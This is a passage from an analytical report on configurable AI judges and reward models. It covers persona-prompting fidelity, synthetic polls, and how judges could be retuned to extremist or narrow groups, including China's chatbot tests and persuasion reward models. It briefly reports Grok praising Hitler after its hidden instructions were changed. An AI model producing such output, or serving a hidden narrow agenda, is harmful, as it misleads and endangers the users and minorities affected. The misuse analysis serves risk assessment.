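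Freedman proposes to retrain only the personal weights of a low-rank reward model, which are easy to retrain. The operator learns the shared components once, then periodically asks a new group of people a small selection of the original questions, fits their weights and adds them to the pool of simulated jurors. To answer a question, the system generates several candidates, each juror ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.

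In one version, which Freedman calls a sliding-window jury, jurors leave the pool after a fixed number of rounds, k. The distance between the jury's values and the population's current values is then at most

estimation error + sampling error + (k − 1)δ / 2

The estimation error comes from fitting each juror's weights imperfectly, and the sampling error comes from using a limited number of jurors. δ is the most the population's values can shift between rounds. If the operator recruits every year and keeps jurors for five rounds, the last term is 2δ, or two years' worth of change. A shorter window would make the jury more current but leave fewer jurors, which would increase the sampling error.

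Nobody has preference data from the future, so Freedman simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with hand-set weights on six moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity. The fitted weights ranked pairs of answers correctly 86 to 91 percent of the time. Juries of 30 then voted on questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When a jury drew equally from all three centuries and each juror voted for one answer, the 16th-century jury's answer won most often on every question. Two of the four voting rules favoured the 20th-century jury's answer on gender equality and marriage. Old values may therefore keep winning if an operator adds new jurors but never retires the old ones.

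The simulation made the method's task easier by supplying the six concerns in advance and having the simulated people differ only in how they weighed them. Real moral change can involve considerations that the original components don't capture. Changing the weights can't add a missing component, and the limit on the error applies only to values that the components can express.

### Testing a system against the people it affects

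An auditor could use a configurable judge to look for outputs that trouble a particular group. Suppose a school's chatbot has given 10,000 answers. Paying parents from several communities to read them all would be impractical, but a judge could estimate how each group would rate them and pick out the 200 that one group would probably dislike most. The auditor would then show those to real parents from that group.

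Such an audit might catch problems that experts miss. Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) point out in *End-User Audits* that experts can test only the hypotheses that occur to them, while users see effects that experts don't. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, laypeople who used the paper's tool, IndieLabel, to investigate Perspective found both the problems that experts already knew about and other biases that nobody had flagged.

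Configurable judges can also provide feedback earlier in development. Developers typically consult affected communities only after releasing a system, according to *Queering the Audits* (2026), although they make the most consequential decisions much earlier. An auditor could run a simulated panel on every draft.

The auditor would still have to define the group carefully. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) describes workshops in which educators in Hawai'i looked for harms in AI outputs. Most found an example about pineapple picking offensive, but some didn't consider it biased. Recognising harm depended partly on cultural knowledge, which differed between Native Hawaiian or long-established residents and recent arrivals from the mainland. Averaging the judgements of a panel labelled "teachers in Hawai'i" could hide objections that depend on this knowledge.

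These findings come from real people, so they don't directly show that a simulated panel would produce the same ones. We can't expect the panel to produce an objection that is missing from the labels or text it learned from. Its most plausible use is to extend a search that community members have begun.

### Why not collect new data?

A community that dislikes the default judge could instead hire its own raters and train its own judge. Gordon and colleagues accept that this works if the operator knows from the start whom to represent and can afford a large dataset. The toxicity dataset they used contained 538,100 ratings. To do this for ten communities, a platform would need ten such datasets and would have to replace them as the communities changed.

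Their stronger reply is that operators often rely on datasets somebody else collected, so they don't know that a group they care about disagrees with the labels. The operator of an LGBTQ+ forum could recruit LGBTQ+ raters, but would first have to suspect that the existing labels were wrong for the forum. With a model of individual raters, the operator can find the disagreement before paying for new data, but only for groups already in the dataset.

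Most ways of retuning a judge also need some new data. Elle tried to avoid this by adding a description of the target group to each question, as a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question with its answer. The effects were small, and most models matched the groups better with no description. Elle tested reward models, and general-purpose language models may respond better to such prompts. But a community that wants a reward model to represent it should expect to supply labels, though perhaps a few hundred instead of half a million.

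## How faithfully a retuned judge represents the group it names

When Elle described a target group to reward models, the descriptions had little effect. General-purpose language models often react more strongly. If an operator adds "you are a Black woman" to such a judge's instructions, its ratings will probably change, but they may not move closer to the ratings Black women would give. Checking this requires collecting ratings of the same items from members of the group.

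In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) ran this check on 23 openly available language models. They used existing data in which people had rated, on a five-point scale, how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite workplace emails were and how intimate tweets were. The paper reports 43,402 ratings of 7,210 texts by 971 people, but its rating counts for the three tasks add up to 47,740, so one of the figures must be wrong. The raters had also reported their gender, age, race and education. Each model rated the texts first without a description of a rater, then with descriptions that gave one or two of these traits.

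### The same average from different opinions

Occhipinti and colleagues compared whole distributions of ratings. For each text, they recorded the probability that a model gave to each of the five ratings, and set these beside the shares of a group's members who had chosen each one. Their similarity score is the measure Elle used:

similarity = 1 − D / 4

D is the earth mover's distance, the average number of steps between the two distributions. It equals the sum of the absolute differences between the model's and the group's shares of ratings at or below each of the first four points of the scale. A score of 0 means that all the model's ratings are at one end of the scale and all the group's are at the other.

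One of the Reddit comments attacks old male politicians for restricting what women can do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated how offensive it was. The table shows their ratings as numbers from 0 ("not offensive at all") to 4 ("very offensive"), along with the predictions of Llama 70B, the largest model in the study.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 1.5 |
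| Four women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 1.5 |
| Llama 70B, described as a man | 12% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 1% | 1.45 |
| Llama 70B, described as a woman | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0.20 |

The men all chose 1 or 2, while half the women found the comment completely inoffensive and one found it very offensive. Both groups have a mean of 1.5, so a judge that predicted 1.5 for everyone would appear to represent both perfectly. But using the men's ratings to predict the women's would give D = 0.5 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1, and a similarity of only 0.75.

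Llama's prediction for men scored 0.91 and its prediction for women 0.67. The model almost entirely missed the women who took some offence. A simulated panel of half men and half women would give the comment about 0.8, but the real raters gave it 1.5. With a threshold of 1, as in the earlier examples, the simulation would reverse the verdict. Eight people's opinions of one comment are very weak evidence about men and women in general.

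### Whose ratings a judge matches by default

Even without a description, the models matched some groups better than others. Most came closer to White raters than to Black or Asian ones. Instruction-tuned models, the kind people normally use as judges, scored on average 0.047 higher in similarity to White raters than to Black raters, equivalent to moving about a fifth of the ratings one step along the scale. Across the three tasks combined, every model was closest to college-educated raters. The models showed no such gap between men and women.

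The order of the groups is more reliable than the size of the gaps. A group with five raters for a text usually has a more spread-out distribution of ratings than a group with one, which makes it easier for a model to match. When Occhipinti and colleagues kept one random rating per group for each text, the gaps shrank, but all the instruction-tuned models still matched White raters best.

The lean towards educated raters depended on the task. On offensiveness, nine of the 12 instruction-tuned models came closest to people with a high school education or less, and Elle found a lean in the same direction in reward models. An operator therefore can't assume that a judge's default population is the same for every task.

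### Naming a group can make the match worse

Averaged over all groups, describing a rater made almost no difference to the instruction-tuned judges. It improved five of them, left two unchanged and made five worse. But this average combines gains for some groups with losses for others. Descriptions of White raters, men and people with a college degree or a high school education brought the judges closer to those groups. Descriptions of Black or Asian raters, women and people with graduate degrees moved the judges away from the people described. (Graduates are an odd member of that list, so a simple division into majority and minority groups doesn't quite fit.)

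Naming the group reduced the similarity between predicted and real ratings more for Black raters than for any other group defined by a single trait. Their loss was 0.033 across the three tasks and 0.074 on offensiveness, which is like moving 30 percent of the predicted ratings one step further from the real ones. On offensiveness, the loss was 0.035 for both Asian raters and women. For Black women it was 0.087, the largest in the study, so a more detailed description didn't fix the problem. Losses were smaller on intimacy, where only Black raters had a reliable one, of 0.018. No minority group had a loss on politeness.

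The average ratings in the table below suggest what went wrong. The table shows how far each group's mean offensiveness rating differed from the mean of all raters, and how far the instruction-tuned judges' mean rating moved when the prompt named that group. Both are in points on the 0-to-4 scale, and they would be about equal if the judges represented the group faithfully.

| Group named | Real difference | Change in the judges' rating |
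|---|---|---|
| White | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Black | +0.21 | +0.32 |
| Asian | −0.01 | +0.04 |
| Men | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Women | +0.01 | +0.16 |
| Black women | +0.24 | +0.42 |

The judges exaggerated the difference for Black raters by about half, and showed a difference for women that is almost absent from the real ratings. Occhipinti and colleagues interpret this as stereotyping, in which describing a group leads the judges to predict that it takes more offence, whatever its members actually think.

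The judges became less similar to Black raters even though their ratings moved in the right direction. The likely explanation is that they already rated the comments as too offensive before anyone named a group, so any further increase took them further from real people's ratings. Across judges and descriptions, the correlation between the rise in the offensiveness rating and the change in similarity was −0.93, meaning that larger increases went with larger losses of similarity.

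For politeness, the same process had the opposite result. The judges initially rated the emails much less polite than people did, averaging about 1.5 compared with 2.3. Adding descriptions generally raised the judges' ratings, which brought them closer to everyone's. Yet only five of the 11 descriptions moved the ratings in the direction that the group actually differed from the average. Asian raters, for instance, rated the emails slightly less polite than other people did, while judges described as Asian rated them more polite than before. An operator who tested only whether the description improved agreement would conclude that it had made the judge reflect Asian raters' views, when it had only reduced the judge's general error in rating the emails.

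Base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't been trained to follow instructions, improved for every group when given a description. This suggests that instruction-tuning is one source of the problem. Base models still aren't the better judges, because their average gain from descriptions was 0.014 and they had started 0.077 behind the instruction-tuned models. Larger instruction-tuned models matched people better overall, but across all 23 models, size had almost no relation to how much a description improved a model.

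These results held up reasonably well to checks. Describing a rater made the instruction-tuned judges worse for all 16 groups under a second style of prompt, in which the model stated its own identity in an interview. When Occhipinti and colleagues counted only whether a model's likeliest rating was also the group's most common one, the effect was still in the same direction for 14 of the 16 groups. But all three tasks were in English, and the data contained too few Hispanic, non-binary or very old raters to include them.

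### Simulated polls have similar problems

The largest model in that study has 70 billion parameters. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) tested three leading commercial models on questions from ten surveys in the United States and Canada, covering topics from health to crime. The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. Both studies used persona prompting, but these models answered survey questions instead of rating texts, so this is evidence from a related setting.

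Persona prompting represented the groups less well than a judge that used the same average estimate for every group would have. That is a low standard, because recalibrating such a judge would not change its panel score, whatever weights the operator chose. The judge would need to get the average from somewhere, however, and Ratto took it from real respondents. The models were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

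*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026), a September 2026 study from the Pew Research Center, tested whether "digital twins", synthetic respondents built from profiles of people, could reproduce the results of high-quality opinion polls. The twins estimated public opinion poorly and made especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. They also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal, according to the study's chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026).

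If almost every synthetic member of a group gives that group's most common answer, a simulation can understate disagreement within groups and exaggerate the differences between them. Suppose that 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another support a policy. The simulation might report 95 and 5 percent, which nearly eliminates disagreement within each group and widens the gap between them from 20 points to 90.

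Other simulations make groups look too similar. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, built 1,000 synthetic Americans from census records and estimated their political attitudes from about 15,000 real interviews. GPT-5.4 then estimated how likely each synthetic person was to choose each answer to 16 questions. The simulated Democrats weren't left-leaning enough, and the simulated Republicans weren't right-leaning enough. Asking for probabilities may have contributed, since a model that avoids extreme probabilities pulls every group towards the middle. Ratto found that gaps between groups were exaggerated on some topics and compressed on others. An operator therefore can't fix persona prompting with a standard correction, such as shrinking every gap by a third.

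Accuracy also depended heavily on how familiar the question was. The simulation by Morris and colleagues missed by only 2.1 points on approval of President Trump, about as close as a second real poll would come, but by 12.8 points on awareness of recent events in Venezuela. A language model's training data includes thousands of published polls about presidential approval, but none about whether a new chatbot's answer to a parent's question is condescending. Judges mostly score unfamiliar items like that one.

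### The 2026 Senate elections

Most tests of simulated polls use questions whose answers the model may have read during training. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* avoids this by forecasting 14 races five weeks before the vote. For each state, the company drew 1,000 personas from a table of the electorate, which it had adjusted to match the 2024 election results and Pew's figures on party identification. GPT-6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Sol, then estimated how each persona would vote.

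| | Synthetic respondents | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The synthetic respondents did slightly worse on every measure, though 14 races is a small sample. Real polls had the same kind of bias. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) found that they generally understated the Democrats' advantage. The simulation usually got the direction of differences between voter groups right but made them too small. It was least accurate about young voters, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. Elections are close to a best case for such simulations, because party loyalty predicts most votes.

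Verasight sells access to a panel of human respondents, so it benefits when simulations perform poorly. Pew has a stake too, since its surveys rely on real people and it doesn't model synthetic opinion, as Deane (2026) explains in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*. Companies that sell simulations have the opposite interest. StatSocial's *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study 2* advertises an average error of 3.3 points across more than 40 studies and puts the error of typical online panels at 5 to 6 points. Neither side's headline figure is neutral, but Ratto's results and those of Occhipinti and colleagues point in the same direction as Verasight's and don't come from a polling company.

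### Errors that cancel until someone changes the weights

A simulation can be much less accurate for the groups within a country than for the country as a whole. In the experiment with 16 questions, the average error was 6.6 points for the country, but 10.4 for independents, 11.7 for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats. In an earlier, simpler test by Verasight, overall results on frequently asked political questions were within four points, but errors for individual groups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest, according to the company's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* (2026).

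The national figures look better because errors in opposite directions cancel. If e_g is the error in the estimate for group g, the error in the panel score is

Σ w_g e_g

A hypothetical judge underestimates Democrats' approval of an answer by 12 points and overestimates Republicans' approval by 12. If the two groups are weighted equally, the errors cancel and the judge appears perfectly accurate. If the operator then gives Democrats 90 percent of the weight, the overall error is 0.9 × (−12) + 0.1 × 12 = −9.6 points.

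A judge that looks accurate for a whole country may therefore be inaccurate when recalibrated to a smaller group. If a vendor shows that its synthetic respondents reproduce a national result, that gives a customer little reason to trust them for a panel of teenagers or evangelical Christians. Simulating more people barely helps, because the errors come from how the model represents each group. When Morris and colleagues increased the number of synthetic respondents from 500 to 5,000, the average error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

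### Past ratings instead of labels

Judges do better when they learn from what particular people have said. In jury learning, most of the improvement over a standard classifier came from each rater's past labels rather than the rater's group membership. Occhipinti and colleagues cite more recent research that also found that a person's past ratings or stated values predict new ratings better than demographic labels do.

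A language model can use such a history without retraining. In *PersonaJudge*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked 32 trained annotators to compare pairs of chatbot answers for helpfulness or harmlessness, and collected 4,200 judgments. The annotators could prefer either answer or choose "neutral". They also watched a replay of their work and explained their decisions aloud. The researchers then put one to eight of a person's past judgments into an AI judge's prompt and had it predict that person's other judgments.

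| Information about the person | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past judgments | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Past judgments and spoken explanations | 50.5% | 53.7% |

Averaged over four models and different numbers of examples, the best combination was 9.9 points more accurate for harmlessness and 5.8 for helpfulness than a judge with no information about the person. Examples from a different person helped far less, so the judge was using information specific to the individual. Logs of how people clicked through the task made the judge's predictions worse.

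The study by He and colleagues didn't compare past judgments with demographic labels, and its gains are modest. The method did no better than always guessing the person's most frequent answer. It also struggled with people who often disagreed with the group. On items where someone disagreed with the consensus, it recovered that person's judgment about 36 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for a random choice among the three options. Capturing those disagreements is a large part of the reason for wanting a configurable judge.

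Much longer histories give better predictions. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes digital twins of more than 2,000 people, each built from one person's answers to over 500 questions. The twins correctly predicted 72 percent of the answers the researchers had held back. They were 88 percent as accurate as people reproducing their own earlier answers, which implies that people matched those answers about 82 percent of the time. The paper warns that this kind of evidence comes from a narrow set of surveys and experiments, some of which the underlying model may have seen in training.

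To get a group estimate from individual histories, an operator has to recruit members of the group. This is slower and more expensive than writing "you are a Black woman", and it can still fail if the recruits are unusual for their group. But the estimate is at least based on what members of the group said.

### What low fidelity means for misuse

None of these studies examined misuse, so what follows is inference. Low fidelity gives some protection against misuse that needs accurate targeting. Suppose a propagandist wants a chatbot to produce messages that retired miners will find convincing, and uses a persona-prompted judge to select them. If the judge relies on a caricature of retired miners, it will select messages that fit the caricature, and many real miners may find them ridiculous. This protection disappears once the propagandist obtains enough ratings from real miners. It is weakest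 when the propagandist belongs to the target group and can supply the ratings without hiring anyone.

Other misuse needs only a plausible label. A company might announce that a panel representing Black women found its chatbot respectful. That label would make the announcement just as useful to the company even if the simulated ratings were nothing like those of real Black women. Low fidelity even makes this misuse easier. Ratto found that different models sometimes misrepresent the same group in different ways on the same question, so a company could try several and publish the most flattering result under the same label. If someone later showed the result was wrong, the company could blame the technology's known limits.

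Honest operators can do harm in the same way. A platform that wants to respect Black users' views on offensive comments might tell its judge to answer as a Black user, and get ratings further from those users' views than it would have without the instruction. Its staff would see the ratings change and could reasonably believe the judge now represented those users.

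## Aiming a judge at an extremist or narrow group

Simulated groups are unreliable, but that would not stop an extremist who can collect a few hundred ratings from fellow members. None of the researchers cited below reports that anyone has done this. They warn about what the methods allow, describe cases of governments and companies imposing their own standards on chatbots by other means, and report experiments on related tasks such as political persuasion.

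### One target, three roles

Suppose members of a hostile group would rate a set of insults against a minority 0.3 on the toxicity scale from 0 to 4, while most people would rate them 2.8. With a removal threshold of 1, a moderation judge retuned to the group would leave the insults up. It might also remove replies that criticize the group, since members could well rate those as highly toxic. The total number of removals might barely change, so a platform that tracked only that number would miss the problem.

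A ranking judge with the same target would be harder to notice. It would move posts the group likes towards the top of everyone's feed and push other posts down. It wouldn't remove any posts, so no user would get a removal notice to appeal.

A reward model could affect the most people, because everyone who used a chatbot trained with it would get answers meant to please the group. Hong and colleagues came closest to testing this when they steered a reward model towards harmful and dishonest answers, but they did not train a chatbot on its choices.

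The target can also be tiny without being hateful. A company could retune its reward model to the tastes of its founder and four colleagues, and its chatbot would learn to express their opinions on taxes, rivals and the company's own products. A very narrow target may be the easiest to represent accurately. Representing a country takes many raters because a sample may differ from the population, but if the target is only five people, they can all rate the items themselves, although each has to supply more labels.

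A narrow group can sometimes decide the result without making up the whole panel. Sorensen and colleagues note that adding up everyone's utility leaves a system open to "fanatical influence". Suppose 95 percent of a panel prefers answer A by 1 point and 5 percent prefers answer B by 20 points. A's average advantage is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05, so B wins. Capping rewards limits this influence. On a scale from 0 to 4, members with 5 percent of the weight can move the average by at most 0.2 points, however strongly they feel.

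### Warnings from the people who build the methods

Gordon and colleagues also warn that an operator could choose racist jurors by accident. They describe jury learning as a form of procedural justice, in that it makes the choice of jurors explicit but doesn't guarantee a fair outcome. They point out that organisations know a good deal about recruiting and training people, and can use this to get the jury they want. This knowledge helps a well-meaning operator, but an operator who wants a racist jury can use it too.

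Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, built a system in which a large language model draws on comments from several smaller models, each trained on text from one community. To represent a neglected community, the operator trains another small model and adds it to the system. Adding a model trained on descriptions of Asian or African cultures reduced the average distance between the system's answers and survey answers from countries in those regions by 5.2 and 6.7 percent respectively. The paper's ethics statement acknowledges that "hateful fringe communities" might seek representation too, and that someone could train a community model on hateful posts. Although the system writes answers rather than judging them, a configurable judge has the same weakness, because the step that adds a neglected community would also add a hateful one.

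*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) likewise warns that people could use methods like the paper's to align models to malicious ends, and calls for research on how to prevent this.

Sorensen and colleagues were less worried. They acknowledged that someone could align a model to harmful attributes, but considered the risk added by their own paper "minimal" because the work was mostly theoretical. That is reasonable for a paper that mainly defines terms, but it hardly applies to the working systems that followed. *Modular Pluralism*, which Sorensen co-wrote, implemented all three kinds of pluralism the same year.

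These warnings show that the researchers saw the possibility of misuse, but each is only a few sentences long and contains no evidence about how likely misuse is. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue more broadly in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for making AI follow human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, but they are concerned with hypothetical future systems that outperform people at virtually every cognitive task.

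*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) makes the most direct argument about present systems. It argues that methods for aligning AI with human values work equally well for whichever values the operator chooses, and that governments and companies already use some of them for censorship and manipulation. For example, developers can steer a model towards their own interests by carefully briefing the people who rate its answers and selecting "only well-disposed annotators". This is very close to aiming a reward model at a narrow group.

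However, the cases they document involve other methods: Chinese test questions and refusal lists, filters that replace a chatbot's answer after it has appeared, and changes to the hidden instructions of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. These cases support their general claim that people use alignment methods to control information, but don't show that anyone has done so by selecting raters.

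### China's tests for chatbots

China's safety tests are the best-documented example of an evaluator whose standard a state chose. Rules that took effect in 2023 require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values" and prohibit content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. According to press reports that Ball and Hackemann cite, the internet regulator had companies prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether their models gave "safe" answers. Companies also needed 5,000 to 10,000 questions that their models had to decline. About half of those concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

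Those figures date from 2024. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has been in force since November 1, 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard sets requirements at several stages of building and running a chatbot.

| Stage | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data | Reject any source in which more than 5% of the sampled content is illegal or "unhealthy" |
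| Labelling | Train and assess the annotators, and have at least one reviewer approve every safety label |
| Training | Treat the safety of the model's output as one of the main measures of quality |
| Testing outputs | At least 90% of sampled outputs must contain none of 31 listed risks |
| Refusing questions | Refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal or unhealthy content, and answer all others |

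The last requirement means a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse anything sensitive. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a company must test its chatbot on 300 questions it should refuse and 300 it should answer. The chatbot has to refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and at most 5 percent of the second.

The test also affects how companies train their models. The standard suggests building a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, using it to improve the model, and then retesting. A developer that does this is training the chatbot to satisfy the evaluator, much as it would with a reward model.

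The standard also regulates who may label the data. Annotators must pass an assessment of their knowledge of the law and the labelling rules and of their ability to identify risks. The assessment doesn't test political loyalty or require annotators to agree with the rules, but it does mean that their labels reflect the official standard instead of their own opinions. Hiring a more varied group of annotators would therefore make little difference.

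China's tests are only an analogue of a configurable judge. They use question banks, keywords, classifiers and human reviewers to apply a written list of risks, rather than predicting what a population would approve of. No operator can switch them to another group's standard on demand. Chatbots' behavior is also hard to attribute to the tests alone. Ball and Hackemann report that Chinese chatbots such as DeepSeek and Ernie Bot refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, but the chatbots' developers also filter the training data and the finished answers. CSET considers it unclear how far China can enforce the stricter requirements while its AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

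A configurable judge might make this kind of control easier. If a few hundred rulings by officials were enough to retune a judge, a government could change what chatbots may say without writing a new rulebook or retraining thousands of annotators. This is an inference, and a government with China's powers can instead block foreign models entirely, as China does. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge this as an objection to their own argument.

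### How much a judge adds

Extremists can already produce propaganda without a judge. They can download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may copy and change, and train it further on their own material. Often they only need to edit a chatbot's hidden instructions, which Ball and Hackemann point out takes almost no computing power and little expertise. Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers from Grok that he disagreed with, and the chatbot's tone soon shifted, apparently because its hidden instructions were changed. One instruction, to be more "politically incorrect", also led Grok to praise Hitler. The target population was arguably Musk alone, and matching his views didn't require a judge.

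A judge can still add something by picking the best of many candidates using a standard that the underlying model would resist. Adams and colleagues had language models score candidate answers on separate qualities, such as care and fairness. A simple formula then picked the answer whose scores came closest to a target profile. When the researchers instead described the target to the models and asked them to choose, the models tended to choose high-scoring answers even when the target was low in every quality. Scoring first and choosing by formula largely avoided this problem.

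This suggests that safety training offers less protection when a model only has to describe an answer. A model that is reluctant to endorse a cruel answer may still accurately recognise it as cruel, and the formula can then convert that judgement into a high score. The operator can also reuse the stored scores for a new target without running the model again. However, accuracy was modest. In one test with two answers to each question, where guessing is right half the time, the method chose correctly 59.0 percent of the time with a small model and 68.4 percent with a much larger one. Describing the target to the models instead gave 52.0 and 57.2 percent. The targets were combinations of qualities, not the preferences of any real group.

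The best evidence on what selection can achieve comes from political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Those in the main test groups talked with an AI model that tried to change their minds on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the main test groups' ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

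To make the models more persuasive, researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the AI produced at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model chose one. The table shows how much this and two other changes added to the average shift in opinion.

| Change | Added shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Reward model chooses replies, two open-weight models | 2.32 points |
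| Reward model chooses replies, commercial models | 0.63 points |
| Telling the AI to use facts and evidence, compared with only telling it to be persuasive | 2.29 points |
| Personalising the conversation | 0.43 points |

The reward model helped the weakest persuader most. It raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9, matching or exceeding that of an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with little computing power could use such methods to promote radical political or religious ideologies. The gain was smaller for commercial models, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar to give the reward model much choice.

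But an instruction to use facts and evidence added about as much as the reward model did, and it requires no data. The gains may add up, since the reward model worked alongside whatever instructions the AI had. Still, most propagandists would probably try the instruction before collecting tens of thousands of conversations.

The study's tests of personalisation are the most relevant to narrow targets. The researchers tried giving the AI a participant's initial opinion and reasons, training it on personal data, and using a reward model that also received facts such as the person's age, gender and party. No method added more than one point. Knowing who the listener is therefore seems to help much less than people often fear, at least for ordinary political issues and British adults. The study did not test recruitment to an extremist movement, where a few vulnerable listeners matter more than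 the average.

This reward model was trained to find replies that change people's minds, whereas a judge retuned to an extremist group would find replies that the group's members like. Those replies may not persuade anyone else. An insult that delights members could easily repel a potential recruit, so such a judge would probably be better at keeping members engaged than at expanding the group. A propagandist who wanted to recruit would need ratings from potential recruits, who are harder to identify and have less reason to cooperate.

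The effects might also be smaller outside an experiment. Participants were paid, and their conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Few people may choose to spend that long arguing about politics with a chatbot. However, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later.

Political campaigns may use simulated voters to avoid the cost of collecting ratings. In Karpas (2026), *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab describes guidelines from his team's 2025 preprint, *Fake Plastic Voters*. The guidelines advise against using simulated focus groups to learn how voters understand politics. A party may use them to test a message or a position, depending on how serious a mistake would be and how closely the simulation resembles real voters. For instance, a party may use them for internal brainstorming but not to decide whether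 to join an alliance.

Novelli also told Karpas that language models imitate average behaviour well but outliers badly. Extremists are outliers almost by definition, so a campaign that asked a model to respond as one would have particular reason to distrust the answer. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaign technology at Syracuse University, said she wouldn't be surprised if a few Senate campaigns experimented with simulated voters in 2026, and expected them to be the next cutting-edge technology in the 2028 presidential race. She was predicting what campaigns in general would do, and neither she nor Novelli described one that had used simulated voters to target an extremist group.

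The evidence suggests that a configurable judge would be of little extra use to someone who only wants a chatbot to produce hateful text, but it could be more useful to someone who already controls a large platform. To apply a fringe standard to millions of posts, a platform owner would otherwise have to instruct thousands of human moderators, some of whom would object, resign or talk to journalists. A retuned judge would apply the standard without their knowledge. Nobody has measured this effect, but it depends on the owner's existing reach, not on the judge being especially accurate or persuasive.

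### Small groups and extremist groups

Forbidding very narrow target populations as a precaution would also stop operators from protecting minorities. Suppose 2 percent of a platform's users belong to a minority and would rate a comment containing a slur against them 3.6, while everyone else would rate it 0.7 because they don't recognise the slur. A panel that mirrors the platform would give the comment 0.02 × 3.6 + 0.98 × 0.7, or about 0.76, and it would stay up. If members of the minority filled half the seats, the score would be 2.15 and the comment would come down.

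Sorensen and colleagues similarly suggest that online communities could align moderation to a jury featuring under-represented users, who sometimes face extra harassment. In the study by Gordon and colleagues, six of the moderators said they considered whether a group was marginalised or had suffered historical harm when deciding how much say to give it. One moderator reduced the representation of groups that might harm minorities. These moderators distinguished between groups by their situation and likely conduct, which a rule based on size can't do.

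Many reasons for aiming a judge at a narrow group have nothing to do with protecting anyone. In VentureBeat's *Stanford researchers propose jury learning as a way to mitigate bias*, Gordon gives the example of a parenting forum, where people without children might not be the right ones to decide which topics are acceptable. Members of a small religious community or a chess club might reasonably want a judge that reflects their own standards, even if most people would find those standards strange.

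Size would also be a poor test because a hostile group can be large. If most people in a country despise a minority, a panel that accurately represents the country will approve of abuse against that minority. Sorensen and colleagues similarly note that a model that reproduces a population's answers in proportion will often give a harmful answer if that answer is common.

Disagreement with the majority doesn't identify extremists either. In the slur example, members of the minority differed from everyone else by 2.9 points, while the hostile group at the start of this section differed from most people by 2.5. Someone who saw only each group's size and its distance from average opinion couldn't tell which one deserved protection.

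A better test would look at how the group's standard affects outsiders. A judge that follows the minority's ratings removes a slur, while one that follows the hostile group's ratings exposes other people to abuse and may silence their replies. It also matters who is subject to the verdicts. A group that applies an unusual standard in its own forum mainly affects people who chose to join, whereas a platform that applies the same standard to everyone affects people who never agreed to it. A private forum can still be harmful, since its members can plan attacks on outsiders.

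Ball and Hackemann offer a version of this test, in which a use of alignment methods is misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decisions. Using a judge that approves incitement against a minority would count as misuse, but using a jury of harassed users normally would not. The second condition would also cover the company that secretly retuned its chatbot to please its founder.

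Ball and Hackemann accept that societies disagree about where free speech ends and punishable hate speech begins. A small religious group that rated any criticism of its beliefs as toxic would remain a difficult case. A judge that followed its ratings could protect members from abuse but also shield their leaders from legitimate complaints. Whether the judge helped or harmed would depend on the comment, so no single decision about the group could settle it.

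Someone also has to decide which groups are extremist. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers may want to disallow some targets, such as hate speech, but warn that the choice may be subjective or arbitrary. A government could label its critics extremist. China's standard requires chatbots to refuse "obviously extreme" questions, and the Chinese state decides which questions count as extreme.

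A rule limiting what a judge may approve, whatever population it represents, is probably safer than a list of groups it may not represent. If a judge must reject incitement to violence even when its panel approves of it, a hostile group gains less from controlling the panel, and a minority can still have a judge that recognises insults directed at it.

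## Presenting one group's preferences as general agreement

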